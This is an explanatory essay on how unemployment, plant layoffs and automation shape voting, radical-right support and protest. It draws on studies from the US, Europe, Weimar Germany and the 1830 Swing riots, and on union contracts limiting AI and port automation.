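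Aytaç and colleagues prefer a third explanation, based on campaign messages. Challengers have good reason to talk about unemployment when it is high and to avoid the subject when it is low. When Bill Clinton accepted the Democratic nomination in 1992, unemployment was about 7.5%, and he said "jobs" thirteen times and "unemployment" twice. Four years later, when the rate was well under 6%, the Republican challenger Bob Dole said "jobs" twice and never mentioned unemployment. Someone who has been out of work for months has had more time to hear these messages while unemployed, and so to shift from blaming themselves to blaming the government.

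The appendix turns this into a small model:

probability of voting = *x* − *d* + *a* × ln(*p*)

Here *x* is the person's probability of voting while employed, *d* is the drop caused by losing the job, *a* is the strength of the campaign's blame message, and *p* is one plus the number of periods out of work. With the illustrative values *x* = 0.7, *d* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.1, the probability first falls to 0.4, then rises to 0.58 after five periods and 0.68 after fifteen. If unemployment is low and nobody campaigns on it, *a* is zero and the probability stays at 0.4.

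### The 2016 experiment

Shared fate and campaign messages would both make the bounce-back stronger when unemployment is high, so voting records alone can't easily separate their effects. To help separate them, Aytaç and colleagues ran an online experiment from 19 to 22 October 2016, less than three weeks before the presidential election. They recruited 750 unemployed Americans, 706 of whom passed an attention check.

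The researchers assigned people at random to three groups. The first read nothing. The second read a short news story about an unemployed woman struggling to find work, which was meant to remind them that others were in the same position. The third read the same story and then a short text that held politicians and the government responsible for unemployment. Everyone then used five-point scales to rate how strongly they felt various emotions about being unemployed and how likely they were to vote.

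| Text | Guilt | Anger | Intention to vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story about the unemployed woman | fell | no clear change | no clear change |
| Added text blaming politicians | rose | rose | rose by about a quarter of a point |

Among people who had not voted in 2012, the blame text raised the intention to vote by about half a point. That is a large effect, about half the one-point gap between people who had voted in 2012 and people who hadn't. The 2012 voters barely reacted, but most were already certain or very likely to vote, which left little room for an increase.

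Respondents said whether they intended to vote just after reading the text, and the researchers didn't check who later voted. Nearly half of the people who read no text said they were certain to vote, and some of them surely didn't. A text that makes someone angry for ten minutes may have no effect on what they do two weeks later, but a real campaign repeats its message for months.

The rise in guilt is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which guilt discourages people from voting. Aytaç and colleagues suspect that upset respondents rated every negative emotion highly. That is plausible, but if so, the scale can't show precisely which emotion made people more willing to vote.

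The experiment shows that feeling less guilty is not enough to make people want to vote, at least when the relief comes from a single news story. It doesn't rule out shared fate, because reading about one stranger is a weak substitute for living on a street where half the adults have lost their jobs. Aytaç and colleagues also say it would be unwise to dismiss the idea. The experiment can't test Rosenstone's explanation either, since neither text changed how much time anyone had. The evidence against that explanation comes from the election data.

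Campaign messages alone don't explain the three elections that don't fit the pattern. Ronald Reagan in 1980, Barack Obama in 2008 and Mitt Romney in 2012 all attacked the party in power over a bad economy, yet turnout didn't clearly rebound in any of those years. In 2008 and 2012 the initial drop was only about four points, which left less to recover, but that is a weaker explanation for 1980. Campaigns that blame the government can probably bring some unemployed people back to the polls, but something else must affect how well they work.

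### When people with jobs react to unemployment

A few months before the main experiment, Aytaç and colleagues tested the same texts on 810 employed people. The blame text had no effect on their anger or their intention to vote, which suggests that such messages work mainly on people who have lost a job themselves. But the story about the unemployed woman raised the intention to vote by about 0.4 points among employed people who had not voted in 2012, according to *Supporting Information for Beyond Opportunity Costs*.

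People with jobs may therefore account for much of the higher turnout in places with high unemployment. Burden and Wichowsky found that turnout in American counties rose with unemployment, and that closer races did not explain the rise. They argue that a worsening economy leads worried citizens to voice their concerns, and they find that high unemployment particularly hurts Republican candidates. An earlier version of the study, summarized in The Journalist's Resource's *Unemployment and voter turnout* (2012), covers the nine presidential elections from 1976 to 2008. In it, a two-point rise in a state's unemployment rate went with a one-point rise in turnout.

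The newly unemployed can't account for this rise. If unemployment goes up by two points, they make up about 2% of the labour force. If 60% of them would have voted anyway, turnout would rise by only 0.8 points even if all the others started voting. Since unemployed people still voted less than people with jobs, most of the additional voters must have been in work.

In the same early version, the state's unemployment rate affected a county's turnout more than the county's own rate did. Burden and Wichowsky suggest that voters hear about the state rate in the news. If so, the unemployment rate nearby affects turnout partly through news coverage, and not only because people notice their neighbours at home during the day.

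Charles and Stephens (2013), in *Employment, Wages and Voter Turnout*, explain the link by time rather than blame or worry. They argue that people who work more have less time to follow politics, so better local job markets should reduce turnout mainly in elections that get little coverage. Consistent with this, they found that better job markets reduced turnout in elections for governor but not for president. Burden and Wichowsky found an effect in presidential elections, so the two studies disagree about the facts as well as the explanation.

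### Scars and stigma in Europe

Unemployment can affect voting even after people return to work. Researchers call this lasting effect a *scar*. Azzollini studied it using European Social Survey interviews with 78,718 people between 2008 and 2016. About 16% had at some time been unemployed for between three months and a year, and about 13% for more than a year.

Azzollini reports that the probability of voting was 85.1% for people with no history of unemployment, 79.2% for those who had a shorter spell and 76.1% for those who had a long one. The "9%" in the study's headline result is the 9-percentage-point gap between the first and last groups. The gap was wider where unemployment was low. The table compares regions and countries with unemployment rates near the bottom and top of the range.

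| Area | Gap where unemployment is low | Gap where unemployment is high |
|---|---|---|
| Large regions | 13.5 points | 4.7 points |
| Countries | 11.2 points | 5.9 points |

Across regions, the gap was narrower where the unemployment rate was higher, because people with a history of unemployment voted more there. Azzollini attributes this to *stigma*, the loss of standing that unemployment brings in the eyes of employers, neighbours and the unemployed person. Where many people have been out of work, unemployment is less shameful and easier to blame on the government. The relevant rate is the one shortly before the election, not the one when the person lost the job, so the scar seems to depend on the person's present surroundings.

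These gaps are probably too large because they include other differences between people who have and haven't been unemployed. Azzollini's main model, which adjusts for class, schooling, income, age and other characteristics, gives an odds ratio of 0.871 for a long spell of unemployment. This means that the odds of voting (the probability of voting divided by the probability of not voting) are 13% lower. At a turnout of 85.1%, the odds are 5.7. Multiplying by 0.871 gives 4.96, or a turnout of 83.2%, so the gap is about 2 points rather than 9.

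The same calculation for the regions gives a gap of about 5 points where unemployment is 3.3% and no gap where it is 20%. The pattern therefore holds, but the gap is much smaller than the headline figure.

In the University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout, says Oxford study*, Azzollini says that stigma affects turnout more than hardship does. The study doesn't establish this, because its models contain no measure of stigma. Azzollini infers stigma from the effect of the unemployment rate, which campaign messages could also explain. Current income accounts for only about a quarter of the effect of a long spell of unemployment, which gives some support for looking beyond hardship. But the survey has only one interview per person and doesn't record exactly when people were unemployed, so it can't show how they voted before they were unemployed.

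In both the European regions and the American elections, unemployment discourages voting less where it is common. Other European findings point the opposite way. Azzollini cites research by Marx and Nguyen (2016) in which high national unemployment made unemployed Europeans withdraw further, and Eurofound's *Unemployed people and those residing in rural areas much less likely to vote* links higher unemployment to more non-voting. The disagreement may come from comparing countries rather than regions. Countries with high unemployment often differ in other ways, such as having less generous benefits, and these differences could discourage voting even if unemployment carries less stigma there. Azzollini avoids part of this problem by comparing regions within the same country.

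### How hiring practices produce self-blame

Looking for work can shape whom unemployed people blame, and most spend far more time applying for jobs than listening to candidates. In *Blame games* (2009), the sociologist Ofer Sharone compared white-collar job seekers in the United States and Israel. Americans tended to blame themselves, while Israelis who had been searching just as long tended to blame the hiring system. Sharone interviewed more than 170 people in 2004–06 and 2011–12, according to Fortune's *It's not just the economy* (2014), and observed support groups in both countries.

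Sharone argues that getting a white-collar job in the United States depends heavily on "chemistry", the personal connection between applicant and employer. Applicants try to show who they really are and why they would fit in, so they can easily take a rejection as a judgment on their personality. After dozens of rejections, many believe that judgment. The same may have happened to the man in Marienthal who wrote 130 applications and got no replies.

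MIT News' *When the job search becomes a blame game* describes how Israeli employers more often use outside firms for the first stages of hiring. These firms test applicants and reject most of them before an employer meets anyone. Applicants try to match a list of required "specs" and keep their personality out of it. Many find the tests unfair, but they take a rejection to mean only that they lacked an item on the list. "In Israel, nobody was blaming themselves," Sharone told MIT News. Sharone adds in the dissertation that this anger at the system leads some job seekers to act together to change it.

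Sharone offers this explanation as an alternative to the view that Americans blame themselves because their culture is individualistic. The interviews make the link between hiring and self-blame convincing, but a comparison of two countries can't rule out culture, which may also have shaped how each country hires. Sharone also studied white-collar workers, and a warehouse worker whose building has closed may search for work differently. Still, the comparison suggests why a bad economy doesn't automatically make people angry at the government, since employers reject applicants individually even in a recession.

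### Which grievances lead to protest

*Precarity and political protest* (Girardi 2026) studies protest because turnout can miss political anger. People may stay home because they dislike every party on the ballot. Galais and Lorenzini (2017) found that grievances about unemployment made people in Spain more likely to demonstrate during the financial crisis. Anger strengthened the effects of economic grievances on protest, while anxiety weakened some of them. This fits the distinction between emotions that lead people to act and those that hold them back, though fear of the future seems to matter here as well as shame.

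Unemployed people do not generally protest more than others. *Are the unhappy unemployed to blame for unrest?*, which uses several surveys from the Arab world, found that they were no more likely than employed people to have taken part in the Arab Spring uprisings. *The Unemployed and the Restless* (2026), published in *Political Research Quarterly*, starts from the older finding that depression and self-blame hold unemployed people back, and looks for the conditions under which they do protest.

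One such condition is whether people's prospects are getting worse or have been bad for a long time. Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues (2019), in *Economic grievances and political protest*, separated the two with surveys from 28 European countries between 2006 and 2012. They counted people as protesters if, in the past year, they had demonstrated, signed a petition, worn a campaign badge or boycotted a product. They then calculated two figures for each person's occupational group:

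lasting disadvantage = group's unemployment rate − country's unemployment rate

worsening prospects = group's unemployment rate now − its rate a year earlier

People protested less if their group had a lasting disadvantage and more if its prospects were worsening. The table applies the average European effects to two groups in Spain in 2012, when national unemployment was 21.1%.

| Group | Unemployment rate | Difference from country | Effect on odds of protesting | Change in a year | Effect on odds of protesting |
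|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers | 33.1% | +12.0 points | −30% | +6.4 points | +15% |
| Large employers and liberal professionals | 9.3% | −11.8 points | +41% | +3.0 points | +7% |

Even a sharp rise in unemployment offset only a little over a third of the effect of the production workers' lasting disadvantage. The same rise in a group used to secure jobs would add to an already high tendency to protest. This suggests that mass layoffs of the same size would produce more protest among people who expected to be safe than among people who were already struggling.

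Both figures are for a whole occupation, and most people in it still had jobs. Once Kurer et al. accounted for occupation and other characteristics, being unemployed made little difference to whether someone protested. When layoffs spread, the protesters may therefore often be colleagues who expect to lose their jobs next.

Kurer and colleagues also counted about 20,000 protests reported by international news agencies. As protests became more frequent in a country, lasting disadvantage discouraged people less, and during the largest surges it no longer discouraged them at all. The effect of worsening prospects grew stronger. In surveys from before 2009 alone, these changes were indistinguishable from chance, so the result depends heavily on the crisis years. Kurer and colleagues think that visible protests make it easier to join in and show people whom to blame. Someone usually has to organize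 the first protests, which is hardest for people who have been struggling for years.

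## Elections after mass unemployment, plant closures and robots

The Nazi Party won the votes of about 15% of eligible Germans in 1930 and 31% in July 1932, while the country was losing more than a quarter of its national product. The best available estimates suggest that unemployed people supported the party less than other Germans did, and that many of its new voters came from groups that the slump had made poorer but not unemployed.

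### Who moved to the Nazis

Germany had a secret ballot, so nobody recorded how a jobless miner or a shopkeeper voted. In *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) estimated how such groups voted from totals for 681 districts. They had each party's votes in each district and, from the 1933 census, the number of people who were self-employed, unemployed or in various kinds of work.

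The totals limit how each group could have voted. Suppose a district has 1,000 eligible voters, 700 of them factory workers, and the Nazis win 500 votes. At least 200 workers must have voted Nazi, even if all 300 other people did, and at most 500 could have. The workers' support is therefore between 29% and 71%. King and colleagues calculated these limits for every district, then used a statistical model to estimate the most likely figures within them. They did this separately for six kinds of area, grouped by religion and unemployment.

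Some earlier historians concluded from the many Nazi votes in working-class districts that workers were voting Nazi. This is the same error as attributing a rise in a town's turnout to its unemployed residents.

| Group | Share of voters, July 1932 | Support for the Nazis compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed (shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers) | 16.4% | far above in most areas |
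| Domestic employees and people helping in a family business or farm | 19.7% | above in Protestant areas, below in most Catholic ones |
| Blue-collar workers | 31.4% | close to average in Protestant areas |
| White-collar workers | 14.4% | close to average in Protestant areas |
| Unemployed | 18.1% | below |

Unemployed voters who turned against the government went mainly to the Communists, and in Protestant areas also to the Social Democrats. King and colleagues explain this by what the parties offered. The Communists had policies aimed directly at people without work. The depression also hurt shopkeepers badly and gave them reason to vote against the government, but they had little use for unemployment benefits and good reason to fear a party that wanted to abolish private property. The Nazis promised to defend small owners against big business and to revive the economy.

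Few voters switched between the Communists and the Nazis. In Protestant areas, only 1 or 2% of people who had voted Communist in 1930 voted Nazi in July 1932, compared with about half of those who had stayed at home or backed a small party in 1930. Some of this second group were people whom the crisis brought to the polls for the first time, but it is hard to say how many, because the small parties' share of eligible voters also fell, from around 10% to 2%, in the same period.

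All these figures are uncertain because King and colleagues knew 11 totals for each district and had to estimate a table with 30 cells from them. They estimate that over 90% of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. That would require almost all of them to have turned out and chosen the same party, in an election where 19% of eligible voters nationally abstained or chose a small party. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size. Self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment seem to have voted strongly for the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party instead. King and colleagues could not explain this exception and say that it may count against their theory.

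Still, the result casts doubt on Lazarsfeld's guess about the Nazis and unemployed men as an account of who voted for the party. The guess could be right about the party's paramilitary units, which needed far fewer people. Below-average support among the unemployed could also have been substantial, since the average in July 1932 was nearly a third of the electorate.

### Did government policy make the swing larger?

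King and colleagues asked which groups moved towards the Nazis more than others. They did not try to explain why nearly every group moved that way at once, which they regard as the usual result when voters punish governments for a disastrous economy.

Other researchers have tried to explain the swing. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, a comparison of interwar countries, found that right-wing anti-system parties gained more from a long slump than from a bad year or two. Naked Capitalism's *Fiscal Austerity and the Rise of the Nazis* (2020), a reprinted column by economic researchers, argues that the German government's spending cuts deepened people's suffering and pushed voters to the extremes. Germany introduced unemployment insurance in 1927 and dismantled it between March 1930 and July 1932, when people needed it most.

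Welfare may have helped the Centre Party keep poor voters in Catholic areas. Domestic workers there were as poor as those in Protestant areas, but many stayed with the party, which ran local welfare programmes through a network of church organizations. They may also have had other reasons to stay. Priests urged their parishioners not to vote Nazi, and in a small village the vote may not have been entirely secret. Nazi farm policy was also unattractive to families in the south and west, who divided their land among their children and did not want a law that forbade it.

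### When an American employer announces a layoff

American law requires employers with 100 or more workers to give at least 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026) linked about 85,000 of these notices to county election results from 1996 to 2024. They compared each county that had a large layoff announcement with up to four similar counties in the same state that had none.

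After a layoff announcement, the share of the county's adult citizens who voted Republican fell by 0.32 percentage points and the share who voted Democratic rose by 0.18, a shift of half a point toward the Democrats. Turnout fell by 0.14 points, though that could be due to chance. The shift was about the same for layoffs outside manufacturing, and it did not measurably change who won.

Most of this shift must have come from the colleagues, relatives and neighbours of the workers named in the notices, rather than from the workers themselves. The median announcement covered 206 workers, or 1.1% of the county's labour force. If about six in ten adult citizens are in the labour force, those workers make up roughly 0.7% of potential voters. The changes in the two parties' votes add up to 0.5%. Unless people were switching parties, about three-quarters of the affected workers would have had to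 start or stop voting because of the layoff to account for this. The Swedish and British studies of individuals found changes of two or three people in a hundred. This is a rough calculation, because some layoffs were much larger than the median, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten to change the conclusion.

Layoff announcements seem to have changed who voted rather than which party people voted for. In a large election survey, people who had planned to vote Republican were no more likely than usual to end up voting Democratic. But after a layoff announcement, turnout among people who leaned Republican fell by 4.2 points relative to turnout among people who leaned Democratic. In a county split evenly between the two parties, that drop would move the gap between them by about two points, four times the change in the official results, so the survey is better evidence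 of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Hernandez Martinez and colleagues suggest that a layoff makes people worry about economic protection, which American voters associate with the Democrats. Democrats then have another reason to vote, while some Republicans feel torn and stay at home. They present this as one reading of the evidence because they did not directly measure the worry or the conflict. It would help explain why layoffs apparently don't benefit the same party everywhere. They cite Dehdari (2022), which found that layoff notices in Sweden moved support to the right, and Upward and Wright (2024), which found that people who lost their own jobs turned against the party in office.

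### How researchers connect votes to robots

A layoff notice has a date and an address. Industrial robots spread slowly, and a factory may simply stop hiring instead of dismissing anyone, so researchers need a different way to find out which places were affected. Most use a *shift-share design*, which predicts how hard a national change should hit each place from the jobs that people there used to do:

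exposure of a town = sum over all industries of (industry's share of the town's jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

Suppose carmakers add 20 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry adds any. A town with 10% of its jobs in car factories has an exposure of 2 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.2. Researchers then check whether voting changed more in the first town than in the second. The robots are the "shift" and the town's mix of jobs is the "share".

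American firms may buy robots for reasons that also affect voting, which makes the effect of the robots hard to isolate. If unions in a state lose power, for example, firms may have less need to replace workers, and the workers may lose a group that reminds them to vote. Researchers therefore predict American robot purchases from those of the same industries in Europe, which don't depend on the strength of American unions. They combine these with each industry's share of local jobs decades earlier.

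Like the mass-layoff design, this one depends on the assumption that car towns and other towns would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Controls for earlier trends and for the size of local manufacturing make this assumption more plausible.

### Fewer voters where robots spread

*Robots, China and Polls* (Chugunova, Juanmarti and colleagues, 2021) applied the design to American presidential elections between 2000 and 2016 and found that one additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered turnout by 0.64 percentage points. A later version, *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023), estimated the drop at about one percentage point. Both versions find that turnout fell, but the size of the estimate depends on choices made in the calculation.

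Here too the effect seems to reach beyond the people who lost work. The later estimate implies about 13 fewer voters for each additional robot, while earlier economic research found that each robot reduced local employment by about six workers. Even if all six had voted regularly and then stopped, they would account for less than half of that fall. They would not fully account for the 2021 estimate either, which was about nine voters. Where robots are introduced, people with jobs apparently vote less too, whereas high unemployment in general seems to bring them out to vote.

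Chugunova and colleagues also estimate that robots reduced turnout in American presidential elections by about a million voters every eight years. This estimate is less reliable because the study only shows that turnout fell in places with many robots relative to places with few. Turning that into a national total requires assuming that robots had no effect on voting in the less exposed places.

The same researchers also studied competition from Chinese imports in the same counties and elections. A typical increase in exposure to robots cut growth in yearly household income by $571 per adult, and a comparable increase in exposure to imports cut it by $762. Yet imports did not reduce turnout in presidential elections and may have raised it slightly in U.S. House elections. Lost income therefore can't fully explain why turnout fell where robots spread.

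Chugunova and colleagues showed 835 Americans a made-up news story about factory layoffs. They randomly assigned each person a version in which the cause was new machines, foreign competition (particularly from China) or a reorganization.

| Answer | New machines | Foreign competition | Reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layoffs were inevitable | 49.5% | 30.3% | 36.8% |
| The federal government could have prevented them | 6% | 21% | 3% |
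| The government should do nothing | 9% | 5% | 11% |

More than nine in ten people who read about machines wanted the government to respond, and they agreed more strongly than readers of the trade story that politicians paid too little attention to the problem. But they doubted that a government could have stopped it. Two of the conditions that Aytaç and colleagues set for anger are that somebody caused the harm on purpose and that the victim can do something about it. Automation meets neither condition when it seems to happen without anyone choosing it or being able to stop it.

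The survey had no question about whether the story made people more or less likely to vote, and most of the readers had not lost a job to a machine. It therefore offers a plausible reason for the difference between robots and imports, but doesn't show that this reason kept anyone from voting.

Campaigns may also discourage voting. In areas with many robots, presidential candidates ran fewer and cheaper television advertisements, which mentioned jobs together with trade more often and social security less often. Chugunova and colleagues think that parties expect low turnout in these areas and spend their money elsewhere, which would give people there even less reason to vote. Turnout may also have fallen because campaigns advertised less.

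### More votes for the radical right

In western Europe, researchers have mostly asked whom people vote for. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. To measure a person's exposure to robots, they estimated which jobs someone of that age, sex and education would probably have held in the same region before robots spread, how easily a machine could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was buying robots. They did not use current jobs because a former machinist who now delivers parcels would look safe from robots.

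People with high exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, reports a difference of 3.5 percentage points between people a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the exposure scale. This is a big difference because average support for these parties was only about 5%. According to Inkstick Media's *The Italian Job*, exposure also moved people towards the radical left, but about a third as strongly.

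In an earlier paper, *We Were The Robots* (2019), Anelli and colleagues gave several reasons for the tilt to the right. Workers at risk from automation tend to want more redistribution, which ought to help the left. But mainstream left-wing parties had moved closer to the mainstream right on welfare, and tight budgets made their promises less believable. Unions, which used to connect factory workers to these parties, had lost members. Radical-right parties offered a broad promise of protection and a return to a time when a man with little schooling could expect a secure job and some respect.

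Many of the people in these studies never lost a job to a robot, because the measure covers anyone who would once have had a good chance of factory work, including young people who never got it. According to a research summary by IFOW, a British institute that studies the future of work, the radical right wins over people who are getting by but fear becoming worse off, while people already in hardship become more apathetic. If so, the workers who still have something to lose cast most of the protest votes, much as the struggling shopkeepers did in Germany.

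### Staying home and voting radical at the same time

*Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez-Rostani 2024) found that in surveys from several rich democracies between 1995 and 2016, workers more exposed to automation were less likely to feel close to a party, vote or protest. Because the study compares different people, part of the difference may come from who works in exposed jobs rather than from automation itself.

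Turnout can fall while the radical right's share of the vote rises, because parties' shares are usually counted among people who voted. If 80 of 100 exposed workers vote, and four of them choose a radical-right party, its share is 5%. If only 70 vote after robots arrive, and six choose that party, its share rises to 8.6%, an increase about as large as in the European study. But the party has gained only two voters, while ten people have stopped voting. A reporter who looked only at the party's results would see a revolt and miss the larger withdrawal.

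Withdrawal and support for the radical right may also reinforce each other. Gonzalez-Rostani describes disengaged workers as a reservoir for radical-right parties, since people without ties to any party are easier for a new one to recruit. If many of the Nazis' new supporters were former nonvoters, this happened on a large scale in Germany.

Exposure to automation had less effect on participation among wealthier people and where unions were strong. Both findings fit the evidence on money and colleagues after a job loss, and the second suggests that an organization can keep people politically active even when their jobs are at risk. But robots also weaken unions. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025) finds that in 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, the share of workers in unions fell in regions more exposed to robots. Anelli and colleagues point out that automation moves jobs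 from factories, where unions are strong, to services, where they have more trouble reaching workers.

### Blaming foreigners for machines

People who think nobody can stop automation may blame something that somebody can stop. Researchers speak of *misdirected blame* or misattribution when workers lose out to machines but want limits on imports or immigration. In *Misattributed Blame?*, Wu (2022) found that American workers in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and favour restrictions on immigration.

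Experiments have found similar results. Anelli and colleagues cite work by the economists Di Tella and Rodrik, who found that people often want protection from imports even after reading that technology or weak demand caused layoffs. They also cite an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, who asked people to choose which workers a company should dismiss. People chose more immigrants when the layoffs were due to automation than when they were due to a general restructuring.

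The pattern in surveys has other possible explanations. Jobs that robots can do are often held by men with little schooling in old industrial regions, who may oppose immigration for reasons unrelated to machines, such as attachment to tradition or fear of losing status. Many also live in places that Chinese imports harmed. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots still predicted radical-right voting after they accounted for nativism, traditional values, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization. This makes it less likely that the link between robots and voting merely reflects those attitudes, but it does not show that the voters were mistaken about the cause of their troubles.

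Welders who know they lost their jobs to robots may still want tariffs because they think limits on imports would bring other factory jobs to town. Voters can also choose only among the parties on the ballot. Some radical-right parties have proposed taxing companies that use robots, so a vote for one of them can be a vote against automation.

The experiments provide stronger evidence because they randomly assigned what each person read about the cause of the layoffs, so existing views can't account for the difference between the groups. But most participants in such experiments are not displaced workers, and choosing whom to dismiss from an imaginary company is very different from choosing a party. It seems fair to conclude that automation makes some people more hostile to trade and immigration, but that nobody knows how much of the radical-right vote this explains.

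The mistake could hurt anyone who makes it. Firms can save on wages by buying parts from abroad or installing machines at home. Chugunova and colleagues point out that if politicians make imports more expensive, firms have a stronger reason to choose the machines. Workers who fear foreign competition keep voting and may get tariffs. Some of the harm would then fall on workers threatened by automation, who are less likely to vote.

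## Resistance by workers who still have their jobs

Workers threatened by automation may vote less than others, but while they still have their jobs they can put pressure on an employer by refusing to work. Displaced workers can't, which is the main reason to think that people who still have jobs are the best placed to oppose job losses. Employed workers also meet every day, and some already belong to a union with officers, a membership list and money. The board of the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes at Google's parent company, told tech workers who still had jobs that they were the best placed to act. Its statement, published by its parent union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), came after Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026.

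This leverage shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a strike costs a company $1 million a day, and replacing some of its staff with AI would save $50 million over the life of a contract. A union that can hold out for more than fifty days makes the replacement a bad deal. If the AI can do half of the strikers' work, the strike costs half as much per day and has to last more than a hundred days. Once the company has dismissed the strikers, their refusal to work costs it nothing. Workers therefore do best to bargain early, before many of them feel threatened.

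### Machine breakers in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) cites them as evidence that people are unlikely to let technology displace them without a revolt. It mentions their attacks on power looms, though the first Luddites, in Nottinghamshire, broke knitting frames. Trade unions were illegal at the time, and wrecking an employer's machines was one of the few ways workers could press him for better pay. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called it "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament responded in 1812 by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

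The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and took their name from "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose name was signed on threatening letters to farmers. Caprettini and Voth (2020) count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties by 1832 in *Rage against the Machines*, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

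Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. Farm workers did it by hand through the winter, when there was little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. One landowner near Canterbury counted 23 barns in a parish without threshing machines, where at least 15 men per barn had work until May. With a horse-powered threshing machine, one worker could do the work of about five.

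Caprettini and Voth report winter unemployment of 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. But the average winter rate in their summary statistics is 12.8%, so the two lower figures probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter.

Because nobody kept a register of threshing machines, the researchers searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes. Some offered a farm for sale or rent with its machine, and others listed a manufacturer's customers. The researchers added machines mentioned in government farming surveys, then compared the result with court and newspaper records of the riots across 9,674 parishes.

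Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded threshing machine and in 13.6% of the others. The true difference may be larger, because the records miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them.

### What the soil shows

The comparison could still mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect, or if some other feature of a parish encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil as an *instrument*, something that affects where machines went but has no other connection with riots. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and it was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay. So parishes with heavier soil should have had fewer machines and, if machines caused riots, fewer riots.

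They had fewer of both. After adjusting for population, occupations and distance from the first riot, a parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a machine:

riots per recorded machine = −0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4

A single machine is unlikely to have set off six riots. If the newspapers and surveys recorded only about one machine in nine, as the 36 parishes out of 320 suggest, those six riots are spread over nine machines, or about 0.7 riots per machine. That is still a large effect, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

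The method fails if soil influenced riots in some other way, for instance because wheat farms treated their workers differently. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with heavy and light soil were similar in population density, occupations and spending on the poor. Soil also didn't predict unrest before 1830. That is partly reassuring, but threshing machines had been spreading quickly since about 1810, so they alone can't explain why the riots came when they did. A poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium probably helped set them off.

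The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where workers could more easily leave for another job. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Both results come from comparisons that don't use the soil method, and Caprettini and Voth call them suggestive. They fit the idea that people fight over a job when they have nothing else to live on. That seems to contradict Marienthal, where people without other work mostly gave up. One difference is that most English farm workers still had work for part of the year, and the first riots came in August, before the threshing season.

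Only some of the Swing rioters still had their jobs, and many had already lost winter work. They had no union and no vote, but they had neighbours in the same position and could reach their employer's barns. Riots were more common in densely populated parishes and near where the first one broke out, which suggests that the number of people nearby and the example of other rioters mattered.

### What the rioters won

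The army put down the Swing riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Judges commuted most of them. In *Captain Swing*, the historians Hobsbawm and Rudé counted 19 executions and 481 people shipped to the Australian colonies.

The riots may have slowed the adoption of machines. In an earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth report that farmers in areas with riots adopted new technology more slowly for decades, and that patenting also fell. The published article leaves this result out, so it deserves less weight than the rest. The article does cite research that credits the riots with helping to bring about political reform. But the farm labourers who took the risks were not the ones who gained most from that reform, because the Reform Act of 1832 did not give them the vote.

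### Two bargains over new technology

Unions now offer workers a safer way to make automation costly. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike on 2 May 2023. Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* dates the end of the strike to 24 September, when the guild and the studios reached a tentative agreement. One striker quoted in The Nation's *These Unions Are on the Front Lines Fighting Against the Uberization* (2023) explained the writers' leverage over the studios: "without us, they have no product at all."

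The settlement allows AI, but its main rule is that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces counts as a script. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a studio can't generate a screenplay, hand it to a writer and pay the lower fee for a rewrite, because the contract treats that person as the first writer. Studios must also tell writers when material they supply is AI-generated, and they can't require anyone to use AI. Writers may use it if the studio agrees.

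These rules protect a writer's pay and credit, but a studio could follow them all and still hire fewer writers. A separate clause addresses this by requiring most series to employ at least three senior writers, and more for longer seasons (DLA Piper, 2023). The minimum doesn't apply if one writer or one team writes every episode.

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won stricter limits on automation with a much shorter strike. About 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association walked out on 1 October 2024 and closed ports that handle roughly half of the country's seaborne cargo. After three days the employers agreed to raise wages by 62% over six years, and both sides postponed negotiations over automation until January. The union then threatened a second strike, and President-elect Donald Trump publicly supported it. The employers settled on 8 January 2025, a week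 before the deadline.

The dock contract runs until September 2030 and keeps an earlier ban on fully automated equipment. Employers can bring in partly automated cranes but, according to press accounts, must add at least one union job for each new crane. Each crane may replace more than one job.

| | Hollywood writers | East and Gulf Coast dockworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of strike | nearly five months | three days |
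| Limit on the technology | AI text can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | no full automation |
| Limit on job cuts | minimum number of writers on most series | reportedly one added job per new crane |
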